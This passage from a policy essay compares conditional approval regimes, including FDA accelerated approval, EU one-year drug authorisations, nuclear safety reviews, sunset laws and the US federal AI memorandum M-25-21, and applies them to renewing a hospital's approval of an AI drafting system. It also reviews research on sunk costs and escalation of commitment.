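Other cases show how much discretion the FDA has kept. The trial of Ocaliva, a liver drug, failed in 2024, and the FDA refused to convert the drug's approval to a regular one but left it on sale while considering more data. In 2025 the FDA found further safety problems and asked the manufacturer to withdraw the drug, and the manufacturer did. Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, also missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial. Treated children improved by 0.65 points more than the others on a 34-point scale, a difference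 that chance could explain. The FDA nevertheless gave the therapy regular approval for children who could still walk, after families and patient groups argued that improvements on other measures mattered to them. A regulator can therefore leave a condition unenforced even when the company has completed the trial and the result is public.

It is too early to say whether the reform has reduced the share of late trials. If the FDA still allows a median of 3.5 years, half of the trials for drugs approved in 2023 would not be due until mid-2026 or later.

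### The case for accelerated approval

Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022) defended the programme in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. All four worked for the drug company Amgen, which has an interest in the programme, but they used public FDA data. Of 278 accelerated approvals, the FDA had converted 139 to full approval in a median of 3.2 years, and 32 had been withdrawn. Of the remaining 107, only 30 had been waiting longer than 3.2 years. They classified 22 of these as on time, five as still approved after a trial that did not confirm a benefit, and three as overdue.

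Twelve of the 22 trials were on time only because the FDA had accepted new dates. Some of the delays had good reasons. In four cancer trials, patients' disease progressed more slowly than expected, so the researchers had to wait longer for enough data. The Covid-19 pandemic caused three other delays. Fixed deadlines would have forced companies to report inconclusive results. But Beakes-Read and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA did not routinely publish the new dates, and they recommend that it publish both the dates and the reasons for them. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell a justified extension from a missed deadline.

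They also describe withdrawals as getting faster, with the median time to withdrawal falling from 10.4 years for drugs approved between 1992 and 2001 to 3.5 years for those approved between 2012 and 2021. Part of this improvement is an artefact, because their data end in December 2021. A drug approved in 2018, for example, could appear among the withdrawals only if it left the market within four years. Later withdrawals of drugs from the 2012–2021 group would raise its median.

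The strongest argument in defence of accelerated approval is that patients get drugs sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each on average. Accelerated approval also brought early HIV drugs to patients. Some drugs approved this way can be expected to fail their confirmatory trials, because an agency could rule that out only by waiting for the results every time.

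The record supports approving drugs early, since companies complete most of the trials and the FDA converts most of the approvals to full approval. But that doesn't excuse leaving a drug on the market for years after its trial has failed. The condition exists for the smaller number of cases in which the evidence turns out badly, and the record in those cases is much weaker.

### The April 2026 deadline for US government AI

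US federal agencies have since faced a similar test with AI. The White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025 and gave agencies 365 days to bring "high-impact" AI under a set of minimum practices. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. For each such use, an agency has to:

- test the system before deployment;
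- assess its impact, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it;
- monitor it during use;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer people a human review or an appeal where appropriate;
- collect feedback from users and the public.

An agency had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply by the deadline. On paper, this was firmer than accelerated approval, because the agency had to stop unless it had met the conditions. The rules did not apply to intelligence agencies, and small, time-limited pilots were exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certified them.

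An agency could also keep a system running with a waiver if its chief AI officer assessed that system and determined in writing that a requirement would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer could not delegate this decision, had to report it to OMB within 30 days, and had to certify every year that the waiver was still valid. The agency also had to publish a summary with its reasons. But the memorandum sets no limit on how many times an officer may certify the same waiver, so one could last indefinitely.

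When the deadline passed, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported a wide range of results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position around the April 2026 deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses in operation; retired four uses or moved them back to an earlier stage |
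| Labor | Listed one high-impact use and reported that it had paused or stopped any use that fell short |
| NASA | Reported safeguards for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one remaining high-impact use in operation had not met every requirement |
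| Energy | Relabelled both of its high-impact uses in operation as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no updated inventory |

The best evidence that the deadline had an effect comes from Veterans Affairs, which reported on 90 uses and took four out of operation. But a completed entry shows only that the department reported doing the work, not how well the system performs. Homeland Security was still using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs during law enforcement operations, and had not published how it met the requirements. Its operations had been limited during a partial government shutdown, but agencies had been preparing for similar rules since March 2024.

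The consolidated inventory for 2025 listed about 3,600 uses of AI, and agencies had retired roughly 9% of them, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies retire software for many reasons, so this figure does not show how many systems failed the conditions. Government Executive (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the inventory, 215 of them at Veterans Affairs. Agencies had decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although they belonged to categories presumed high-impact under the memorandum.

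Some of those decisions may well be right. The Energy Department relabelled Microsoft's Copilot for office software, for example, which staff may mostly use for routine writing. But the test is easy to interpret too loosely. The invented hospital could claim that its AI drafts are never the principal basis for an order, because a pharmacist checks each one. That claim would exempt the system from every safeguard, including any check on whether the pharmacists still read the drafts. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

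The wording may also explain why waivers were so rare. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) required agencies to provide information about waivers, but FedScoop found only one in use at the Energy Department, and few if any elsewhere. The Energy Department's waiver excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, even though the department had labelled the tool as not high-impact. A waiver leaves the other requirements in force and comes up for certification every year. Deciding that a system is not high-impact removes all the requirements, and the memorandum does not require annual confirmation of that decision, so an agency that wants less work has good reason to choose the label over a waiver.

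Disputes over the high-impact label continued after the deadline. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Under the memorandum, pre-employment screening is presumed high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses, and in September its inspector general called for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

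### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug's chemical composition stays the same during its confirmatory trial, so a result in year three applies to the drug that patients are taking. An AI system may change several times in that period. If the hospital's supplier replaced the model every six months, a 39-month study would span six replacements, and most of its data would describe models no longer in use. M-25-21 partly allows for this by requiring agencies to plan a reassessment after a "significant modification", meaning one that makes earlier evaluations misleading. But the agency running the system decides whether a change qualifies.

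AI studies can also be much faster than drug trials. Cancer researchers may have to wait years to learn whether patients live longer, while the hospital could compare error rates on wards with and without the AI within weeks. It could randomly choose which wards get the AI first, which would avoid the recruitment problem that damaged the Makena trial. The conditions on an AI approval should therefore fall due sooner, preferably before the next model version is released.

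Drug regulators also have a clearer idea of what to measure. They can still disagree about a surrogate, as they did over Exondys 51, another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Key FDA staff thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal level of a muscle protein, and the agency approved the drug in 2016 on levels below 1%. Because the staff had a specific threshold, everyone could see how far short the drug fell. For most uses of AI, nobody has agreed on a comparable threshold or shown that a good test score predicts fewer injuries or fairer decisions. M-25-21 requires testing and monitoring but sets no error rate at which a system fails, so an agency could complete every required practice and still run a system that makes many serious mistakes.

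The FDA is also independent of the companies whose trials it demands, and it can take their products off the market. Under M-25-21, the chief AI officer must promote AI within the agency, oversee compliance with the safeguards and decide on waivers. OMB can ask for reports, but it does not license each system. The Makena case shows that an outside regulator can be slow even with legal authority, so an agency enforcing conditions on its own systems may well be slower.

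Whoever pays for a system can sometimes enforce a condition that the approver has left weak. After the FDA gave accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, Medicare decided to cover drugs of its type only if more evidence was collected. The hospital could hold back part of the supplier's annual fee until the outside pharmacists deliver the month-nine study. It should then pay the money whatever the study finds, because a supplier paid only for a good result would have a reason to influence the study as well as to help finish it.

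## Making renewal a real decision

The month-nine study may arrive on time and still change nothing if nobody has to decide anything when it does. The expiry date on the hospital's record forces a decision, because the software stops drafting on 30 September 2027 unless Dr Marsh signs a new record. But she could sign it in five minutes without reading the study, or the hospital could extend the old record because the committee is busy.

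Older fields have several ways to make a permission lapse or reopen it for debate. They differ in who must argue for continuing it and in what happens if either side does nothing.

| Design | Who makes the case | If that party does nothing | If the decision-maker does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| European conditional drug authorisation | The company | It expires after a year | It stays valid, if the company applied on time |
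| Ten-yearly nuclear safety review | The plant's operator | The operator breaks a legal duty, but the licence usually continues | The plant usually keeps running |
| US authorisation to operate software | The staff responsible for the system | Permission ends on its termination date, if it has one | The same |
| Sunset clause in a law | The law's supporters | The law ends | The law ends |

### Europe's one-year drug authorisations

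*Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) allows the European Commission to authorise a medicine for a serious disease before the company has comprehensive clinical data. The company must complete specified studies by published dates, and the package leaflet must tell patients that the authorisation is conditional. The authorisation lasts one year. At least six months before it expires, the company must apply for renewal and report its progress on the studies. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) then has 90 days to advise whether the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks, and whether to change the studies or their deadlines. The Commission makes the final decision.

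The first application therefore arrives around month six, with at most half a year of new evidence to assess. If the company applies on time, the authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides, however long that takes. The drafters wanted medicines to leave the market only for public health reasons. This rule protects patients from losing a drug over late paperwork, but the expiry date then puts pressure only on the company, not on the regulator.

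Refusals have been rare. EMA's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a review of the first ten years, counted 30 authorisations up to June 2016. The Commission had converted 11 to standard ones, companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and none had been revoked or suspended.

A later group of 26 cancer drugs gives a better idea of the refusal rate. Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, followed them until March 2025. By then, ten had standard authorisations, 14 were still conditional and two had left the market, one after EMA's committee advised against renewal. Based on the study's dates, the drugs passed about 70 anniversaries while conditional, so roughly one annual renewal in 70 ended in refusal. Four of the 14 still-conditional drugs had passed the last study deadline set at approval, one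 by three years. The regulator may have moved those deadlines, so the companies were not necessarily in breach.

Renewal changes the conditions more often than it ends the permission. *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (2019) examined 69 obligations for 26 medicines authorised between 2006 and 2016. Regulators changed 27 of the obligations (39%) after authorisation, but only four of the changes were substantial.

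Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how long a refusal can take. According to EMA's *Translarna*, the drug was authorised in July 2014. The first confirmatory study failed, but suggested that the drug might help patients whose walking was in progressive decline. In 2016 the committee asked for a second study of these patients. After 18 months, the distance they could walk in six minutes had fallen by about 82 metres with Translarna and 90 metres with a placebo, a difference that chance could explain.

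The committee first advised against renewal on 14 September 2023. The company twice asked it to re-examine its advice, the Commission sent the question back once, and a court judgment led EMA to convene new expert advisers. The Commission refused renewal on 28 March 2025, according to EMA's *Translarna*, and the drug stayed authorised for the 18 months in between. PTC Therapeutics told families in its *Update to the Duchenne Community* (2025) that individual countries could still allow access even after the refusal.

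The company had the burden of proving that Translarna worked. The committee could therefore refuse renewal because two studies had failed to confirm that it did, without having to prove the drug ineffective. *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence*, written before the refusal, used Translarna to argue that conditional authorisations are barely reversible in practice. The refusal shows that they can be reversed, although slowly.

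Japan has a stricter rule for regenerative medicine, such as treatments made from living cells. *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval of regenerative medicine* explains that conditional approval ends automatically if the company does not obtain standard approval within a set period. Officials can still extend that period, as they did for HeartSheet, a heart treatment conditionally approved in 2015, before expert advisers rejected it in 2024.

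### Do few refusals mean that the threat works?

A low refusal rate could be a sign of success. A company that expects a serious review may finish its studies, report bad results early and withdraw a failing drug, leaving the regulator little to refuse.

The cancer drug Lartruvo seems to fit this explanation. Manellari, Musazzi and colleagues report in *Marketing authorisations for unmet medical needs* that its manufacturer had until January 2020 to submit its confirmatory trial, but gave EMA preliminary results a year early. The drug then left the European market for lack of efficacy. But the manufacturer also withdrew it in the United States, where accelerated approval has no annual renewal, so the threat of non-renewal cannot be the whole explanation.

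If the threat worked generally, companies should also meet their deadlines. EMA reported that they generally did, and that they submitted 20 of 61 sets of data more than a month early. *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* found that data arrived late for 55% of obligations. The two counts cover different sets of obligations, so both could be correct. Even so, the 55% figure suggests that companies don't take the threat seriously.

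Strict screening at the start could also keep renewal refusals low. In the first ten years of conditional authorisation, 22 other applications did not succeed, in every case because EMA's committee judged that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. Some weak drugs may also leave the market without a refusal, but Manellari and colleagues found that companies had withdrawn only three of 71 conditional authorisations (4.2%), compared with 16.3% of standard ones. Many of the conditional drugs were recent, though, and had had less time to fail commercially.

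The share of renewals refused is a poor test of the process because it includes drugs that deserved renewal. A better test is whether drugs lost their authorisations when the evidence turned out badly. Translarna, Lartruvo and Blenrep (the cancer drug that EMA's committee advised against renewing) all did, after confirmatory trials failed. Renewal was therefore more than a formality in these cases, but the decisions depended on the trial results, and the yearly renewal date alone had little effect.

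### Nuclear reviews against current standards

Many countries require a nuclear plant's operator to carry out a periodic safety review about every ten years. European Union law also requires this. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide to these reviews lists 14 subjects, including the plant's physical condition, ageing, hazards, staff and emergency plans. The operator compares the plant with current standards as well as those it was built to, and proposes reasonably practicable improvements. The regulator then decides what the operator must do.

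This comparison with current standards makes the review more demanding than a check that nothing has changed. An AI system would need testing against the attacks known at the time of the review, even if it passed every test available when the hospital approved it.

Regulators rarely refuse renewal outright and usually give the operator a list of required work instead. In 2011 the French regulator allowed the first reactor at Fessenheim to run for ten more years on condition that its operator, EDF, thickened the concrete floor beneath it by mid-2013. EDF did the work. In 2021 the regulator set conditions for running 32 of France's oldest reactors beyond 40 years, including changes to limit the damage if a reactor core melted.

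A count of refusals would also miss plants that close because the improvements cost too much. The Swiss utility BKW decided in 2013 to close its Mühleberg plant in 2019, partly to avoid the investment that longer operation would have required. This is some evidence that a review can work without refusals. The clearest evidence is improvements that operators would not otherwise have made, so anyone reading a renewal record should look for changes as well as refusals.

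In countries such as France and Britain, a nuclear plant's licence has no fixed end date. This is a weakness, because a plant whose review is late or poor can keep running unless the regulator intervenes. Ten-year reviews also depend on the plant changing slowly. A hospital whose supplier replaced its AI model every six months would go through 20 versions between reviews.

### Software that keeps its permission while staff fix it

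The authorisations to operate that US officials sign for government software are closer to the AI case. The official accepts the remaining security risk, and the staff responsible for the system keep a plan of action and milestones, which lists known weaknesses with planned repairs and dates for each. Until 2016, federal policy required a new authorisation at least every three years. Agencies can now replace that cycle with continuous monitoring, and NIST's risk management framework lets them drop the authorisation's termination date if the monitoring is good enough.

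Monitoring can find a problem within days instead of years. FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use, has traditionally required monthly scans and given suppliers 30 days to fix high-risk weaknesses, 90 days for moderate ones and 180 days for low-risk ones. But without an expiry date, permission continues unless the official decides to end it, and known weaknesses can remain unfixed if staff keep postponing the repair dates.

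An expiry date does not help if nobody enforces it. In 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which holds records on federal employees, found that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation that year were running without a valid one. The inspector general recommended that the agency consider shutting them down, but it kept them running. In April 2015 its chief information officer extended every authorisation that had expired or was due to expire through September 2016. That summer the agency disclosed that intruders had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. The case shows that an agency can treat an expired permission as valid when it depends on the system, though it does not prove that a timely review would have kept the intruders out.

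### Laws that end unless legislators renew them

A sunset clause ends a law, programme or public body on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue it. This puts the burden on supporters more firmly than the other designs do, because the law ends if the legislature doesn't vote in time.

Texas has used the method since 1977. A commission reviews about 130 state agencies, usually every 12 years, and an agency closes unless legislators pass a bill to keep it. The state has abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged others. Over roughly four cycles, fewer than one in ten reviews ended in outright abolition. Many reviews also changed how the surviving agencies work.

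Automatic expiry can also threaten bodies that nobody wants to close. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, because legislators were using the bill as leverage in an unrelated dispute. The governor had to call a special session to keep the board from closing. A hospital could face the same problem if a manager delayed renewing approval for a useful AI system to win a budget dispute.

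A renewal can remove the expiry date that made it necessary, as happened with the USA PATRIOT Act. Congress set 16 of the Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept expiry dates for the other two, including the power the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that power lapsed in June 2015, Congress restored it the next day in a law that ended the bulk collection. The power lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress did not renew it.

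The powers that kept an expiry date were debated again, whereas the 14 permanent ones did not have to be. Renewing an AI approval should therefore be a separate decision from removing its expiry date. Dr Marsh might be allowed to grant another year, but removing the expiry date would require a separate finding that the hospital had met every condition. European drug rules make this distinction, since a company can obtain a standard authorisation only after it has fulfilled its obligations.

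### Proposals for revocable AI certificates

Two proposals from 2026 would make permission to use an AI system depend on its current condition. One of them, *AI Deployment Authorisation*, describes authorisation as "a continuing state, not a one-time approval". An authority would issue a digitally signed certificate linked to the exact evidence behind its decision. It could suspend or revoke the certificate if a serious incident occurred, the evidence proved false or incomplete, the system changed beyond its authorised scope, or regulators changed the required standard. A public log would show whether the certificate was still valid, and insurers could refuse to cover a system without one.

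Under the proposed scoring rule, a system would pass if each of five scores reached a minimum, but one of those scores measures risk, defined as the expected probability and severity of harm. Read literally, the rule would make a more dangerous system more likely to pass. The risk scale is presumably meant to be reversed, but the rule must specify this because software enforces the certificate automatically.

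*R-BED* leaves more decisions to people. It treats an expired authorisation as no authorisation and requires a new record for each renewal. If a change casts doubt on some evidence, the organisation may rely on that evidence for the existing permission only until a stated retest date, and may not cite it to justify wider use. If the evidence becomes invalid, the responsible person has to review the authorisation, but the system does not stop automatically, so it could keep running if the review is slow.

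Both proposals are untested, so nobody knows whether either would lead to better decisions. *AI Deployment Authorisation* reports no trial or pilot, and *R-BED* acknowledges that its components lack empirical validation.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* borrows its certificates from website security, where experience gives reason for caution. Browsers have often accepted a website's certificate when they could not reach the service that reports revocations, because blocking the site would have annoyed users. In 2025 the industry decided to cut the maximum life of these certificates from 398 days to 47 by 2029, in stages, partly because revocation was unreliable. Short lives work for websites because software can check who controls a web address in seconds, but no comparable check exists for whether pharmacists still read AI drafts carefully.

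### How long an approval should last

If a change can happen at any point between reviews, the organisation waits on average half the interval for the next review to start, which is six months with annual reviews and six weeks with quarterly ones. The review itself also takes time. At the pace of the external review of DeepMind's safety case, quarterly reviews would need 16 person-months of work a year, and each would end just as the next began.

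A short interval also leaves less evidence to review. The hospital's three wards produce about 2,500 orders a month, so the planned study of 20,000 orders needs eight months of data. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, no version is in use long enough. If the hospital studied three months of orders instead, it would have 7,500. With the same limit of 5 errors per 1,000 and the same 5% risk of wrongly supporting the claim, the study could find no more than 27 errors and still support it. If the true rate were still 4 per 1,000, the chance of supporting the claim would fall from about two in three with the larger study to about one in three with the smaller one, so the hospital would often have to restrict a system that was within the limit.

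No single interval solves this, so the hospital needs one review tied to the model and another tied to the calendar.

Under the hospital's record, the old permission ends as soon as the version changes. Before drafting resumes, the hospital could test the new version by having it draft 3,000 past orders for which pharmacists have already established the right answer. If it makes no dangerous errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of such errors for orders of that kind. One ward could then use the new version for two weeks, with every draft still checked. The hospital should ask the supplier to keep the old version available for two months, so that service continues during these tests.

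An annual renewal can cover what a test of the model would miss, such as tired pharmacists, the growing difficulty of switching systems, and many small changes that each seemed harmless. The evidence for renewal should identify the model version used for each order, because pooling results from two versions could hide the poor performance of one. The hospital may need data from other hospitals using the same version to reach a firm conclusion.

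The hospital can then work back from the expiry date. The study's results are due on 30 June, and Dr Marsh should decide by 31 August, so that the wards have September to prepare to write orders themselves if she refuses renewal. If she had to decide on 30 September, a refusal would disrupt the wards overnight, and she would have a strong reason to renew regardless of the results.

### Signs that a renewal is empty

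Copied text is the easiest sign to find. Some repetition is harmless, because the wards and the purpose may be the same. But if the hospital's new record repeats last year's list of defeaters word for word, even though the supplier has changed the model twice, somebody has probably copied the judgement without reconsidering it. Comparing the two files takes minutes, and the committee should ask the author to explain each important unchanged passage.

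Unchanged evidence is a more serious problem. The renewal file should show which results are new since the last decision, and which of them could have led to a refusal. If the only new entry is another year without accidents, the hospital has learned little about rare harms. It has also learned little if the study is still "in progress" and the file gives a later completion date without a reason.

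A committee can also renew an approval without making a real decision. Its file may describe renewal in detail but include no plan or cost estimate for stopping, which leaves renewal as the only option it can choose. The committee may approve every file without asking a question or changing a condition. The hospital could test the committee's review by planting a serious flaw in a practice file, such as a missing month of error counts, and seeing whether the committee finds it before anyone signs.

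The hospital should decide in advance how to handle late reviews, because by the expiry date the people who rely on the system will usually want an extension. It could allow one 30-day extension, signed by someone senior to Dr Marsh, with the reason recorded. During the extension, only one ward would keep using the system, and no new software could connect to it. If the review is unfinished after the 30 days, the system would stop drafting.

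## Choosing who reviews the original decision

In 2027 Dr Marsh will decide whether to renew an approval she signed in 2026. If the month-nine study goes badly, refusing would mean telling her colleagues that the wards had relied for a year on something she perhaps should not have allowed. She may look for reasons to doubt the result, such as unusually strict outside pharmacists or a busy winter. Some of those reasons could be valid, but she would probably look harder for them than someone who had no part in the approval, and she might not look at all if the result were good.

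Psychologists have offered two main explanations for this leniency. One is that people defend a decision because they made it, in which case a new reviewer should judge it more fairly. The other is that people continue because they hate to waste what somebody has already spent, in which case a new reviewer may be just as lenient.

### Experiments on responsibility and waste

*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) tested how personal responsibility for a decision affects later investment, using 240 business students. Each played a finance executive at a struggling company. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive an extra $10 million, and the others learned that another executive had chosen. All of them then read five years of results showing that the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.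 Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it the most, about $13 million on average, compared with between about $8 million and $9.5 million for the chosen division in the other three groups.

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) focused on waste. Students imagined running a company that had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper plane of the same kind. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the rest of the budget to finish the project. Another 60 students considered whether to spend $1 million on the same plane, despite the same competition, before the company had invested anything. Only 10 agreed.

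Arkes and Blumer also described the half-built plane to 58 students as another company's project. Of these students, 37 (64%) still made the mistake of recommending that it be finished, compared with 85% of those who imagined running the company. In a separate experiment about ski trips, whether participants had paid for the trips or won them made no clear difference, so Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion about personal involvement.

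The plane experiment has a weakness, because the project that money had already been spent on was also nearly finished, and people may just like to finish things. Arkes and Blumer avoided this problem in a field experiment at a university theatre, where they randomly gave some season-ticket buyers a discount. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, while the two discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. During the second half of the season, the groups did not differ significantly. The sample was only 54 people, but the experiment measured real attendance.

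Money already spent can also distort a forecast. Students who imagined that they had invested $10 million in the plane put its chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% among those who imagined having invested nothing. If safety reviews work the same way, an organisation that has paid for an AI system may underestimate its danger as well as tolerate it, and that error would be in the risk assessment before anyone made a decision.

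### How well the findings have held up

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 98 measurements of the effect from research published between 1976 and 2013. It found clear evidence for the effect, although the size depended on the kind of decision. When people had already paid for something and only had to decide whether to use it, the effect faded with time, as it had at the theatre. It was stronger among students and young people, so student experiments may exaggerate what a hospital board would do. Training in economics did not reliably protect people from it.

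The sunk cost effect is far from universal. In Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, participants worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then exchange it for one that was plainly better. Only 23% kept the worse ticket. Roughly a third of the effect came from people's tendency to overvalue what they own, whether or not they worked for it.

Staw's finding about responsibility is less secure. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition in which people had chosen a failing division, and saw no escalation. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used Staw's scenario with 365 Polish participants, about 50% more than in the original. Participants gave more money to whichever project was doing well, and it made no difference who had chosen it. A preregistered study, *A Replication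 and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

Staw's responsible students briefly justified their first choice in writing, a step that Białek and colleagues left out because it could have influenced the result in other ways. This difference may matter for safety approvals, because people who approve AI systems usually write down their reasons and sign them. Nobody has established that written justification is what commits people to a choice, but if it is, we can infer little from the failed replication about somebody in Dr Marsh's position.

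Assigning a new reviewer is a sensible precaution, but its benefit is uncertain. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) tested whether handing responsibility to someone else reduces escalation, and FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, classes the outcome as mixed. People can also feel bound by what somebody else has invested. Olivola (2018) ran eight experiments with 6,076 participants and found, for example, that people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake when another person had put effort into baking it.

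### When the role does the work

People can defend a bad approval even if they didn't grant it. In Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, groups of participants played company managers deciding what to do about a dangerous drug that was already on sale. None of the 57 groups in the standard version would withdraw it, and 79% took active steps to stop others from removing it. When Armstrong described that decision in a questionnaire, 97% of respondents called it irresponsible. The participants had no careers at stake and had not developed the drug. Playing the role of manager was apparently enough to make them keep it on sale, which suggests that a new reviewer with the same boss and targets as the original decision-maker may not judge the approval afresh.

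Regulators have a reputation to protect, even though they have no product to sell. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued that an agency's power rests largely on its reputation. Companies, doctors, patients, courts and politicians defer to the agency because they think it is competent and careful. That gives officials a reason to approve slowly. If a drug they approved kills people, the victims are easy to see and the officials are easy to blame. Patients who die while the agency waits are much harder to identify, unless they organise, as people with AIDS did in the 1980s.

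After approval, the same concern for reputation can make an agency slow to withdraw a drug. Withdrawal leads people to ask why the agency approved the drug, so officials may want stronger evidence than they would need if they were judging it for the first time. Once the public knows about the harm, though, keeping the drug on sale may look worse than admitting a mistake. An agency that cares about its reputation is therefore most likely to delay while the evidence is ambiguous or confidential, which is also when a prompt reversal would prevent the most harm.

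### The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft in 2017, issued an emergency directive on 7 November telling airlines how pilots should respond if the nose kept moving down.

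In early December, FAA staff estimated that without a software fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which they expected to grow to about 4,800 aircraft. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

The agency acted as it did partly because it expected the directive to reduce the danger and Boeing to deliver the new software within months. The 15 crashes were spread over decades and a fleet many times larger than the one then in service. The Lion Air aircraft also had a history of maintenance problems, and a different crew had survived the same fault on it the day before.

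A rough calculation shows how the estimate could reassure people. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean about one per 10,000 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft flying for five months would add up to about 150 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the repair would be about 1.5%. But the fleet had flown roughly the same amount before the Lion Air crash, so by the same calculation that crash also had only a 1.5% chance. A reviewer could have concluded that Lion Air was very unlucky, or that the estimate was too low.

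The FAA's interim directive also relied on the original certification's assumption that pilots would recognise the fault quickly and respond correctly. The first crash was a reason to question that assumption. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, but one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012, and Boeing had not told the FAA.

On 10 March 2019 a second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after. The FAA at first said it had no basis to ground it, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to stop flights, as NASA's managers had done before Challenger. The agency grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage pointed to a link between the crashes.

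The Democratic staff of the House transportation committee published the results of an 18-month investigation in September 2020. They blamed faulty assumptions and concealment at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They concluded that Boeing and the FAA had gambled with public safety between the two crashes.

The case does not prove that officials were protecting their own earlier approval. The committee put much of the blame on the FAA's closeness to Boeing, whose employees did much of the certification work for the agency, and on information that Boeing withheld. Foreign regulators also let the MAX fly after the first crash. They had relied heavily on American certification, and the FAA's estimate became public only at a congressional hearing in December 2019. After the second crash they probably knew less than the FAA, but several acted sooner. Not having made the original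 decision seems to have helped them only once the danger was obvious.

### Five remedies, and the evidence for each

An organisation can give approval and later surveillance to separate offices. At the FAA, one branch both certified designs and ordered corrections to aircraft in service. The FDA had two offices, but they had unequal power. After the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, David Graham, an FDA safety officer, told a Senate committee that the staff who approved a drug also decided what to do about later evidence against it. In 2006 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, confirmed that the drug safety office could only advise. That year a committee of the Institute of Medicine recommended that the two offices share authority over drugs already on sale, because the staff who approve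 a drug know most about it. Separating the offices achieves little if the surveillance office has no authority, and there is no good measurement of how much separation helps when it has some.

The evidence for outside auditors is better, provided that the organisation under audit doesn't choose or pay them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant hired its own pollution auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants went on to cut their pollution.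 The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, but it does show that outside auditors may still report what a company wants when the company hires them.

Evidence from outside the laboratory gives some support for bringing in reviewers who did not sign the approval. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. When senior managers left, their banks became more likely to set money aside for bad loans and to write them off. The new managers had not made those loans, so they lost less by admitting that borrowers would never repay. They may also have benefited, since a manager who declares every loss in the first year can blame a predecessor and show improvement later. A new medical director could likewise be too quick to condemn the AI system that Dr Marsh approved.

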